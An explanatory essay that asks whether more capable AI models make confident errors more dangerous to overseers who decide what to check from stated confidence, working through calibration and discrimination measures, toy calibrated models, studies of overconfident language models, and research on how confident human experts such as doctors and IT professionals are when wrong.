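# Does increasing AI capability make confident errors more dangerous to human overseers?

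## The question, and how a model's confidence is measured

An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept, check or reject what an AI model produces. Models produce answers, code and reports faster than people can read them, so overseers check part of the output and accept the rest unchecked. Many choose what to check by how sure the model sounds. This works well when the model sounds unsure of its wrong answers, but badly for confident errors, which are wrong answers given with no hedge or with high stated confidence (80% or more, unless a study uses a different threshold). The question is whether confident errors become more dangerous to overseers as models become more capable, meaning more accurate at a given kind of task.

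Suppose an analyst at an investment firm gets 1,000 answers a week from a language model that reads company filings, and has time to check 100 of them. Each answer comes with the model's confidence as a percentage, and the analyst checks the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. The analyst will probably check a misread growth rate marked 60%, but will use one marked 99% in the firm's valuation without checking it.

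Some companies do use a model's confidence to decide which predictions people review. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs a service that can send human reviewers either the predictions below a confidence threshold set by the customer or a random sample. According to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested several versions of this kind of rule on about 6,100 questions that financial analysts had written about the filings of large US companies. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got roughly 30% of them wrong. Wang ranked its answers by the probability the model assigned to each one being true. A reviewer who checked the lowest-ranked tenth would have caught 22% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth, but would still have missed most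 of them.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that rising capability makes confident errors more dangerous depends on four linked claims. Each needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

Premise 1: Stronger models state higher confidence when they are wrong.

Premise 2: Overseers give that confidence more credence than it deserves.

Premise 3: Overseers therefore catch fewer of the errors.

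Premise 4: The loss from the errors they miss outweighs the fall in the number of errors.

Premise 1 is about models alone, and simple arithmetic explains part of it. Premise 2 is about people. An overseer who knows from past records that answers marked "99%" are right 85% of the time can read "99%" as 85%, so the inflated number does little damage. Premise 3 connects the first two, but overseers might also miss more errors for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for instance, argues that the errors in AI-generated research will not resemble human errors, so reviewers may struggle to spot them.

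Premise 4 requires more than a drop in the share of errors the overseer catches. Suppose a weaker model makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers and the overseer catches 80, so 120 get through. If a stronger model makes only 100 errors, fewer get through even if the overseer catches none of them. For premise 4 to hold, the overseer must have been catching most of the weaker model's errors, or the newly missed errors must do much more harm each.

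### What "more dangerous" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring confident errors in different ways. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. The weaker one gets 300 wrong, 90 of them confidently, and the stronger one gets 100 wrong, 60 of them confidently. The share of errors that are confident doubles from 30% to 60%, while the number of confident errors per 1,000 answers falls by a third, from 90 to 60.

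Neither figure measures how much harm gets past the overseer. If the overseer catches every doubtful error and misses every confident one, 60 errors get through where 90 did before. But people tend to give more serious work to a better model, and if each missed error now does twice as much harm, total harm rises by a third. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when checking time is limited, an answer's priority should depend on how likely it is to be wrong, its impact, the resources review takes, and whether review can fix the problem.

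Published figures do not always make the denominator obvious. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, put 60 cases on Indian contract law to three chatbots and reported a "High-Confidence Error Rate", which covers wrong verdicts that the chatbot rated at 9 or 10 out of 10. Meta AI's rate of 31.7% sounds like a share of its mistakes. It is in fact 19 cases out of all 60, and one would need the total number of wrong verdicts to work out the share. Wang's results allow both calculations. Qwen3-8B was confidently wrong on 19% of all questions and unsurely wrong on 11%, so about 63% of its errors were confident. ("Confident" there means that the model gave the same answer in eight further attempts, not that it stated a high number.)

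Premise 1 concerns the first of these quantities, the share of errors that are confident. Premise 4 depends entirely on how much harm gets past human overseers.

### How a model shows confidence

A model's stated confidence includes both the numbers it gives and the words it uses. An overseer can ask for a number from 0 to 100 alongside the answer, and researchers usually do this because numbers are easy to score. In ordinary use, models more often show confidence through wording, such as "probably", "I am not certain", or a flat assertion. Comparing words with numbers requires a conversion table. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its table from a meta-analysis of how people read 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". The scoring instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) place a sentence with no hedging, or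 a short decisive answer, near 100, which is why an unhedged wrong answer counts as a confident error.

A model also signals confidence by answering when it could have abstained, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) uses this signal in an audit of six leading models that searched folders of financial documents. It counts a wrong answer as a "committed error" unless the model answered only because its search budget had run out. The count does not depend on the confidence percentage attached to the answer.

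A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists these probabilities, alongside elicited numbers and hedged wording, as a way to measure a model's confidence. Overseers seldom see them. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed what the large closed models return to programmers and found that Anthropic has never supplied token probabilities for its Claude models, Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and OpenAI returns them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) presents a tool that colours each token by its probability for providers that still disclose it, including DeepSeek and xAI. But someone reading a chat window has little to go on beyond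 the confidence number the model states, its wording and the fact that it answered.

In small models, these signals hardly measure the same underlying thing. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five versions of the open model Qwen2.5 for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They decided before the experiment that the formats would need a rank correlation of at least 0.60 to be treated as interchangeable. The number and the label correlated at 0.13, the label and the choice at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07.

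The strangest mismatch is in the last pair, between the confidence a model states and its choice to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in nearly nine cases out of ten, yet passed in 27% of those cases. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and bigger ones may well be more consistent. Still, readers need to know which signal the researchers measured to interpret any result about "confidence".

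### Calibration, overconfidence and expected calibration error

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and eight are right, it is calibrated at that level. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explain that if only 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.8 turn out true, the source is overconfident, and if 95% do, it is underconfident. They also stress that calibration is a property of many judgments, so one false statement given a probability of 0.7 doesn't show that the source is miscalibrated. Ten answers are also too few to judge calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, but they are enough to show how the measures work.

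Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. A model that averages 90% confidence over ten answers and gets seven right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Because the measure is an average, it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives five answers 90% confidence and gets three right, then gives five more 50% confidence and gets four right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its measured overconfidence is zero, even though it was overconfident by 30 points on the first five answers and underconfident by 30 points on the other five.

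Expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to catch this. It groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group without regard to sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. In the last example the model is 30 points too high in one group and 30 points too low in the other, so its ECE is 30 points.

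### Why a calibrated model can be no help

A model that marks every answer "70%" and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence figures are useless to the analyst who can check only a hundred answers, because they don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The analyst might as well choose the hundred at random. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the general trick of replacing every confidence figure with the model's overall accuracy, which gives an ECE of zero but discards all information specific to the individual case.

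The analyst needs discrimination, which means confidence that is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The simplest measure is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones, which Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) call the slope in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*. Studies of AI more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

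The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and Yates and colleagues note that someone who guesses between two options and always says 50% scores 0.25.

The measures can give different results for equally accurate models. Suppose three models each give ten answers and get seven right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 100% to five answers, all of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right. Model C assigns 100% to its seven right answers and 90% to its three wrong ones.

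| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| ECE (points) | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Slope (points) | 0 | 43 | 10 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Errors found, on average, by checking the three least confident answers | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |

Model C has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, and all its mistakes are confident errors. An overseer who ranks its answers by confidence and checks the bottom three still finds every mistake. An overseer who skips every answer at 80% or above would check nothing and find none. The danger Model C poses therefore depends heavily on how the overseer uses its confidence levels. Ranking requires only discrimination, but applying a fixed cutoff, or accepting an answer unchecked because its stated confidence is 90%, also requires calibration.

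Yates and colleagues also give a formula, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, that splits the Brier score into three terms: how mixed the outcomes are, minus discrimination (Murphy's "resolution"), plus calibration error. The first term is 0.21 for all three models because each gets seven out of ten right. For Model A, the other two terms are zero. Model B has a discrimination term of 0.09 and no calibration error. Model C has the full 0.21 for discrimination, but its inflated figures give it a calibration error of 0.243.

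Real systems come close to Model A, and sometimes they are overconfident as well. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a text classifier on a task about empathy. The classifier gave 78% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or more, but it was right on only 38.3% of those, compared with 37.1% of all items. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder case on 842 questions. After they converted the verbal labels to calibrated probabilities, the labels had about half the ECE of another confidence signal, agreement among ten sampled answers. But they also had only half its resolution, because the converted probabilities were mostly close to the models' average accuracy. A comparison based on ECE alone would therefore favor the labels, even though they are worse at showing which answers need checking.

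The Brier score is harder to game in this way. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, it is a proper scoring rule, so a source gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. But it also rewards accuracy, which complicates comparisons between weak and strong models. A model that marks all ten answers 90% scores 0.33 if six are right and a better 0.17 if eight are right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proves that, under conditions that models usually meet, higher accuracy improves the Brier score even when confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stays the same. A stronger model can therefore score much better while being just as confident in its mistakes.

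## Why a better-informed source can be surer when it is wrong

Premise 1, that stronger models state higher confidence when they are wrong, can hold even when calibration is perfect. Suppose a source gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. All of its errors then have 70% confidence. If the source learns enough to give every answer 90% confidence and be right 90% of the time, it is still perfectly calibrated and makes a third as many errors, but each error now has 90% confidence.

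### The formulas

Most sources vary their confidence from answer to answer, so the general case takes some algebra. Here c is the confidence in a single answer, and m is the average of c over all answers. The variance V is the average squared distance of c from m, which measures how widely the source's confidence varies. If the source is perfectly calibrated, an answer with confidence c has a chance c of being right. The source's overall accuracy is then m, and its error rate is 1 − m.

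To get the average confidence on wrong answers, weight each answer's confidence by its chance of being wrong:

mean confidence on wrong answers = average of c(1 − c) ÷ average of (1 − c)

The divisor is 1 − m. The top line is m minus the average of c², and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the top line is m − m² − V, or m(1 − m) − V. Dividing gives

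mean confidence on wrong answers = m − V/(1 − m)

For right answers the weight is c instead of 1 − c. The average of c² divided by the average of c is (m² + V)/m, so

mean confidence on right answers = m + V/m

Both formulas start from m, the source's average confidence. Confidence on wrong answers averages less than m because a calibrated source makes more of its mistakes where its confidence is low. The size of this gap depends on V, which is 0 for a source that never varies its confidence and so is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The formula divides by the error rate because confidence across all answers, right and wrong, must average to m. When errors are rare, their average confidence must be further below m to balance the many right answers slightly above it.

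Subtracting the first formula from the second gives V/(m(1 − m)). For a calibrated source, this is the slope that Yates and colleagues use to measure discrimination.

Calibration alone doesn't determine V. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains on half the days. V is zero for a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%, and 0.25 for one who is always certain and always right.

Higher capability therefore affects confidence on errors in two ways. It raises m, which increases that confidence. It also changes the discount V/(1 − m), which grows if the source spreads its confidence more widely or makes fewer errors with the same spread. A larger discount lowers confidence on errors, so the net effect depends on whether m or the discount rises more.

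### Three calibrated models

Suppose three perfectly calibrated models each answer the same 1,000 questions. (They are also called A, B and C, but have nothing to do with the three in the earlier table.)

- Model A says 60% on 500 questions and 90% on the other 500.
- Model B says 60% on 100 and 90% on 900.
- Model C says 60% on 100 and 99% on 900.

Model A gets 40% of its first group wrong and 10% of its second, for a total of 200 + 50 = 250 errors. Its average confidence is 75%, and its confidence in each answer is 15 points above or below that, so V is 0.15², or 0.0225. The formula gives a mean confidence on errors of 0.75 − 0.0225/0.25 = 0.66. The same steps for the other two models give the rest of the table. An error counts as confident if the model's confidence was 80% or above.

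| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| Errors | 250 | 130 | 49 |
| Confident errors | 50 | 90 | 9 |
| Share of errors that are confident | 20% | 69% | 18% |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 66% | 81% | 67% |
| Mean confidence on right answers | 78% | 88% | 97% |

From A to B, total errors fall by almost half, but confident errors rise from 50 to 90. From B to C, both fall. Accuracy improves in both steps, but Premise 1 is true only of the first.

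A model makes more confident errors when it improves on questions it used to answer with low confidence, and fewer when it improves on questions it already answered confidently. Between A and B, confidence on 400 questions rises from 60% to 90%. Model A got 160 of those wrong, all with low confidence. Model B gets only 40 wrong, but all 40 are confident errors. Between B and C, no question crosses the 80% line. The answers that were already confident become more accurate, and their errors drop from 90 to 9.

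The number of confident errors must eventually fall as accuracy approaches 100%, because total errors fall toward zero, but the share of errors that are confident can still rise. For example, a calibrated model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer makes only about 10 errors in 1,000 answers, all of them confident.

### When the source can tell how good its information is

The figures for A, B and C are invented, so they don't show that information would ever spread a source's confidence in these ways. Psychologists have studied the closely related question of how a person's confidence in wrong answers changes as a task gets easier. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, simulated an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence to choose between two options and then states the exact probability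 of having chosen correctly. They found that how confidence in wrong answers changes depends on whether the observer can tell easy cases from hard ones.

Their example is a driver judging whether a traffic light is red or green. In heavy rain the driver has a blurred impression of the colour and can also see that it is raining, and should be less confident for both reasons. In clear weather, a driver who takes the weather into account should be more confident, even on the rare occasion when they mistake the colour. Confidence in errors therefore rises as the task gets easier, provided the driver can tell how clear the view is. Otherwise it falls, because in easy conditions misleading evidence is rare and usually weak, so the driver feels unsure when it occurs.

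Rausch and Zehetleitner report that in experiments where people judged which of two countries had the larger population, they were less confident in their errors on easier questions, but when they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, they were more confident in their errors on easier cases. In the dot experiments, people could see how orderly the motion was as well as its direction, so they may have been able to tell how easy each case was.

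An easier task isn't the same thing as a more capable model. But a calibrated model resembles the driver who can see the weather, because its confidence reflects how good its information is. The observer's equations can be solved for someone who always knows exactly how clear the evidence is, at three levels of clarity with 1,000 cases each:

| | Weak evidence | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
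| Accuracy | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Errors | 309 | 159 | 23 |
| Confident errors | 30 | 45 | 9 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 64% | 71% | 75% |

Confident errors become more common and then less common, as they do from A to B to C, but here nobody set the confidence levels by hand. Mean confidence on errors rises at both steps, whereas it did not rise from B to C. The share of errors that are confident also keeps growing, from about a tenth to about two fifths.

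Some commercial models show a similar rise and fall. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had AI models decide which of two answers was better and give a probability for each verdict. They were testing a rule that accepts verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more and sends the rest to a stronger model. On 350 difficult pairs, JEV, a very cheap model that returns only verdicts and probabilities, made 75 errors, 9 of them with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 44 errors, about 30 of them at that level, and GPT-6 Astra made 24, about 6 of them at that level. The rule would have accepted the most errors from Gemini, which ranked second of the three in accuracy.

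JEV and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on 1,500 easier pairs, at 92.5%. But 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 21% of JEV's. None of these models is perfectly calibrated, and they come from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability. It does show that accuracy is a poor guide to how many confident errors to expect.

### Is the worry an artefact?

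A figure calculated only on wrong answers can mislead. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on cases selected by their outcome can make an ideal forecast look worse than a bad one. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster makes the best possible use of the evidence, and another adds 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all cases, the second forecaster's average error is about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But over the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, it is smaller (1.16 against 1.35), because adding 2.5 to every forecast helps when the outcome is extremely high.

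Mean confidence on errors has the same weakness. It makes model B look worse than model A, although both are perfectly calibrated, and a source could do well on this measure by always stating low confidence. Lerch and colleagues point out that the problem goes away if the evaluator groups cases by forecast instead. Exactly 90% of B's "90%" answers are right, so grouping them this way shows no fault in its calibration. Differences in accuracy also distort comparisons between real models, so *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* equalises accuracy before comparing their calibration.

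The objection is right that high confidence on wrong answers doesn't prove that a model overstates its confidence. But an overseer can still miss more errors from a calibrated model than from a weaker one. Suppose the overseer skips every answer at 80% or above, checks all the others and catches every error among them. Then 50 of A's errors get through, 90 of B's and 9 of C's. The overseer catches 80% of A's errors but only 31% of B's. As a result, more errors reach the valuation or the report from B than from A, even though a smaller share of B's answers is wrong overall (13% against 25%).

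However, the overseer made only 100 checks on B, compared with 500 on A, and this accounts for the whole difference. If the overseer made another 400 checks on a random selection of B's confident answers, they would find 40 more errors on average and miss 50, the same number as for A. With only 100 checks on each model, the overseer would miss 210 of A's errors and 90 of B's. Assuming that only the 400 questions that moved up changed, B is at least as likely as A to be right on every question. So with the same number of well-chosen checks, the overseer should never expect to miss more errors from B than from A.

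When models are calibrated, then, overseers miss more errors because their rule has them check fewer answers as the model's confidence rises. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much work the checks take. Each of the 400 skipped checks had a one-in-ten chance of finding an error, and an overseer who set the cutoff at 80% had already decided that such checks weren't worth making. The overseer can also estimate the number of missed errors in advance, since 900 unchecked answers at 90% confidence should contain about 90 errors.

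### Adding overconfidence

That forecast of the damage is wrong when the model is overconfident, as many are. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could detect false or unsupported content in AI-written text. It found that all six were overconfident, the two GPT-6 models more so than the others.

Suppose B still reports 90% confidence on 900 questions but gets only 80% of them right. It now makes 180 confident errors and the same 40 doubtful ones, for a total of 220, which is still fewer than A's 250. But an overseer who skips B's confident answers would expect to miss 90 errors and would actually miss 180, compared with 50 for A.

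Extra checking no longer closes the gap. With 500 checks on each model, 100 of B's errors get through and 50 of A's. B does better only when each model gets fewer than 250 checks. With 100 on each, for example, 180 of B's errors get through and 210 of A's. Overconfident B does better than A on the 400 questions that A found doubtful, but worse on the 500 that A answered with 90% confidence and got 90% right. A careful overseer would have checked many of the doubtful answers anyway, so much of B's improvement removes errors that checking would have caught, while its extra errors are among the answers least likely to be checked. In this example, premise 4 can hold even though the stronger model makes fewer errors and the overseer checks just as much.

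The same amount of overconfidence increases errors by a larger proportion when the stated confidence is higher. If a model is right ten percentage points less often than its stated confidence implies, a hundred answers marked 60% contain 50 errors instead of 40. A hundred marked 90% contain 20 instead of 10, and a hundred marked 99% contain 11 instead of 1. If Model C were right on 89% of its "99%" answers instead of 99%, it would make 99 confident errors instead of 9, more than a calibrated Model B makes. A very capable model can be much safer than its predecessors for an overseer who skips confident answers, but only if its near-certain answers are right about as often as their stated confidence implies.

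Sánchez found that one leading model fell far short of that standard. GPT-5.6-sol answered 41 questions three times each, with only the relevant documents to search. It stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5. A calibrated model with that average would get about 2 wrong, but the automatic grader marked 21 wrong. Sánchez later found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true number is probably lower. The grader would still have to be mistaken about 19 of the 21 for the model's confidence to match its accuracy.

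## How confident human experts are when they are wrong

One way to test premise 1 on people is to check whether experts are more confident in their wrong answers than non-experts are. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts.

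Experts can be less overconfident than non-experts overall and still be as confident or more confident in their wrong answers. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, explains in a summary that the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right. Suppose a non-expert gets 50 of 100 questions right, with an average confidence of 75% on the right answers and 70% on the wrong ones. The non-expert's overall average is 72.5%, which is overconfident by 22.5 points. An expert gets 80 right, with an average confidence of 85% on those and 75% on the other 20. The expert's overall average is 83%, which is overconfident by only 3 points, even though the expert was more confident in the wrong answers than the non-expert was. Overall overconfidence is therefore a poor test of premise 1.

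Han and Dunning also found that experts scored about as low as non-experts on Murphy's resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because the maximum resolution is m(1 − m), where m is a person's accuracy. That maximum is 0.25 for someone who gets half the questions right and 0.16 for someone who gets 80% right, so an expert with the same resolution as a less accurate non-expert has usually come closer to the maximum.

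*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) looks like contrary evidence. The researchers gave 537 UK adults 30 true-or-false statements about viruses, vaccines and probability, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale. They tested whether the least informed people were the most overconfident, as a popular version of the Dunning–Kruger effect holds, and found that they were not. People with higher scores were more confident in their right answers, but confidence in wrong answers was about equally low at every score. The best-informed people were therefore clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the worst-informed showed hardly any difference.

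The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since neither found that people who knew more were less sure of their wrong answers. In the British study, they were as sure of their wrong answers as people who knew less, but surer of their right ones, so their errors were easier to pick out. However, McIntosh and colleagues recruited members of the public, and someone who scores well on a general quiz may differ from a professional who works in the field every day.

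Feeling like an expert can also have a different effect from being one. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) studied people who claim to know terms that the researchers invented, which is always an error. They had reported in 2015 that people who consider themselves experts are more likely to make such claims. In 2024 they pooled 17 of their studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that varied how much people knew. People who actually knew more about a topic claimed to know fewer invented terms. This effect was modest, and it was strongest among people who thought of themselves as experts, who were otherwise the most likely to make false claims.

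### Ranges that are narrower but miss as often

Experts can show how uncertain they are about a quantity by giving a 90% interval, a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. Every miss is therefore a confident error. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half were about the university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. This made it hard to mistake the effects of age or education differences between the groups for effects of expertise.

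Within each subject, ten questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of American households with an internet connection, and ten asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates at the university. A calibrated person's intervals would contain the true value 90% of the time.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true value, percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
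| Intervals containing the true value, quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| What other students predicted for the percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

On the percentage questions, experts knew more but were almost as overconfident as novices. The midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, which cancelled the gain. For example, if a novice's best guess is typically off by 20 points and the novice allows 15 points either side, an expert who is typically off by 10 points and allows 7.5 either side will miss equally often. The expert's estimate is still more useful, because the guess is closer to the truth and the range is narrower. But anyone who relies on the stated 90% confidence will be wrong about as often with the expert as with the novice.

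On the quantity questions, experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but this time their intervals were no narrower than the novices', and their hit rate was modestly higher. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers was responsible. The true answers to the IT questions averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough. The researchers expect that experts and novices will usually have similar hit rates.

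Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that the exception may be important. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* compared the 75% intervals that 93 experts and 1,459 non-experts gave for four outcomes. A calibrated person's intervals should contain three of the four. The median was two for experts and zero for non-experts, even those who were good with numbers. On average, an expert's intervals contained about 46% of the outcomes and a non-expert's contained 12%. Knowledge improved calibration here, but the experts' intervals still missed more than half of the outcomes, when the experts expected them to miss a quarter.

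McKenzie and colleagues also review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Professional currency forecasters predicted exchange rates better than amateurs did, but their 90% intervals contained the true rate no more often than the amateurs' intervals. Graduate students in finance were more overconfident than undergraduates when they predicted stock prices, although the two groups made very similar predictions.

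In their second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results of the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth. They also expected experts' ranges to contain the true value 75% of the time, which was 31 points too high, while their prediction for novices was only 7 points too high. They made this mistake about both groups of experts, the IT professionals and fellow students answering questions about their own university. They seem to have assumed that people who know more about a subject also know how far to trust their knowledge. An overseer who assumed the same about a more capable model would trust its confidence too much, which is premise 2.

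### Doctors at different stages of training

In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) compared people at three stages of a medical career: 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty physicians. Each person read nine difficult written cases and listed possible diagnoses for each. The researchers counted a list as correct if it included the true diagnosis. They measured confidence by asking how likely the person would be to seek help with the case.

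The abstract gives the split between overconfident and underconfident mistakes, and Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005) gives the accuracy figures and how often confidence matched correctness. Together they allow an approximate breakdown by stage:

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses per 100 cases | 74 | 56 | 50 |
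| Wrong and confident, per 100 cases | 5.5 | 15.2 | 13.0 |
| Share of wrong diagnoses held confidently | 7% | 27% | 26% |
| Share of right diagnoses held confidently | 37% | 50% | 54% |
| Share of confident diagnoses that were right | 63% | 59% | 68% |

Residents made about a quarter fewer errors than students but nearly three times as many confident ones, the same pattern as calibrated models A and B in the earlier example. Faculty made slightly fewer errors of both kinds than residents. The students' confidence was also the best guide to whether they were right. They were about five times as likely to be confident when right as when wrong, compared with about twice as likely for residents and faculty. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the cases were too hard for the students and that the students knew this.

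However, willingness to seek help is an imperfect measure of confidence. Students expect to ask for help, while a senior physician may be reluctant to ask even when unsure, which could account for part of the difference. The last row of the table is reassuring in one respect, because a confident diagnosis was right about six or seven times in ten at every stage. Someone who knew that figure could have trusted confident diagnoses from all three groups about equally.

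The public shows a similar pattern on science quizzes that allow "don't know" as an answer. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) reports that wrong answers were most common among people with intermediate knowledge. People who knew very little mostly answered "don't know", while people in the middle guessed more. The most knowledgeable people gave fewer wrong answers partly because they had few questions left to get wrong. But that can't explain why the least informed people also gave fewer wrong answers than those in the middle, since they had the most questions to get wrong.

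In dermatology, beginners were the worst at judging their own accuracy. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to nearly 70 people, who chose one of three diagnoses for each and gave a confidence from 33% to 100%. Medical students were overconfident by 14.8 points, residents by 5.5 and certified dermatologists by 6.3. Discrimination, measured with a rank correlation called gamma, was 0.07 for students, 0.23 for residents and 0.35 for dermatologists. A gamma of 0.35 means that when a dermatologist gave a right and a wrong diagnosis different confidence levels, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time. For students the figure was about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

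The format may explain why these students did badly and Friedman's did well. Friedman's students had to think of a diagnosis themselves, and someone who can't think of one has good reason to feel unsure. Helm's students always had three plausible diagnoses on the screen. But the groups in this pilot study were small, and the gap in discrimination between residents and dermatologists could be due to chance. Training also did not make errors harmless. In about 12% of responses to the ten photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the participant both chose the wrong diagnosis and recommended doing nothing.

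The difficulty of a case can matter as much as who diagnoses it. In a study of written cases, 118 American internists correctly diagnosed about 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. This is an instance of the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on the hardest questions. The more confident the internists were, the fewer further tests they requested, so high confidence on a hard case could remove the chance to correct a wrong diagnosis.

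In the broadest review of this research, *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which analysed calibration. They found little evidence that clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy at any level of experience, with some studies reporting overconfidence and others underconfidence. Experience did seem to help clinicians recognise complex cases and adjust their confidence. Some factors, such as irrelevant patient information, raised confidence without improving diagnoses. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and most of them used written cases, so its conclusion may not apply well to doctors with real patients.

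### Experts who are well calibrated

Calibration varies among experts. *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* summarises earlier research in which weather forecasters and expert bridge players were well calibrated in their own fields, while physicians and lawyers were not.

Auditors also did fairly well when researchers asked them to estimate the balances in financial statements. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the auditors were underconfident at the 50% and 80% levels, where their intervals were too wide. Their 98% intervals contained the true balance 93% of the time, which is far better than usual for such high confidence, but the 7% miss rate was still more than three times the expected 2%. The auditors' calibration may owe as much to the experiment as to their profession, because the experimenters had given them detailed training in probability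 and let them revise their answers, and there were no novices for comparison.

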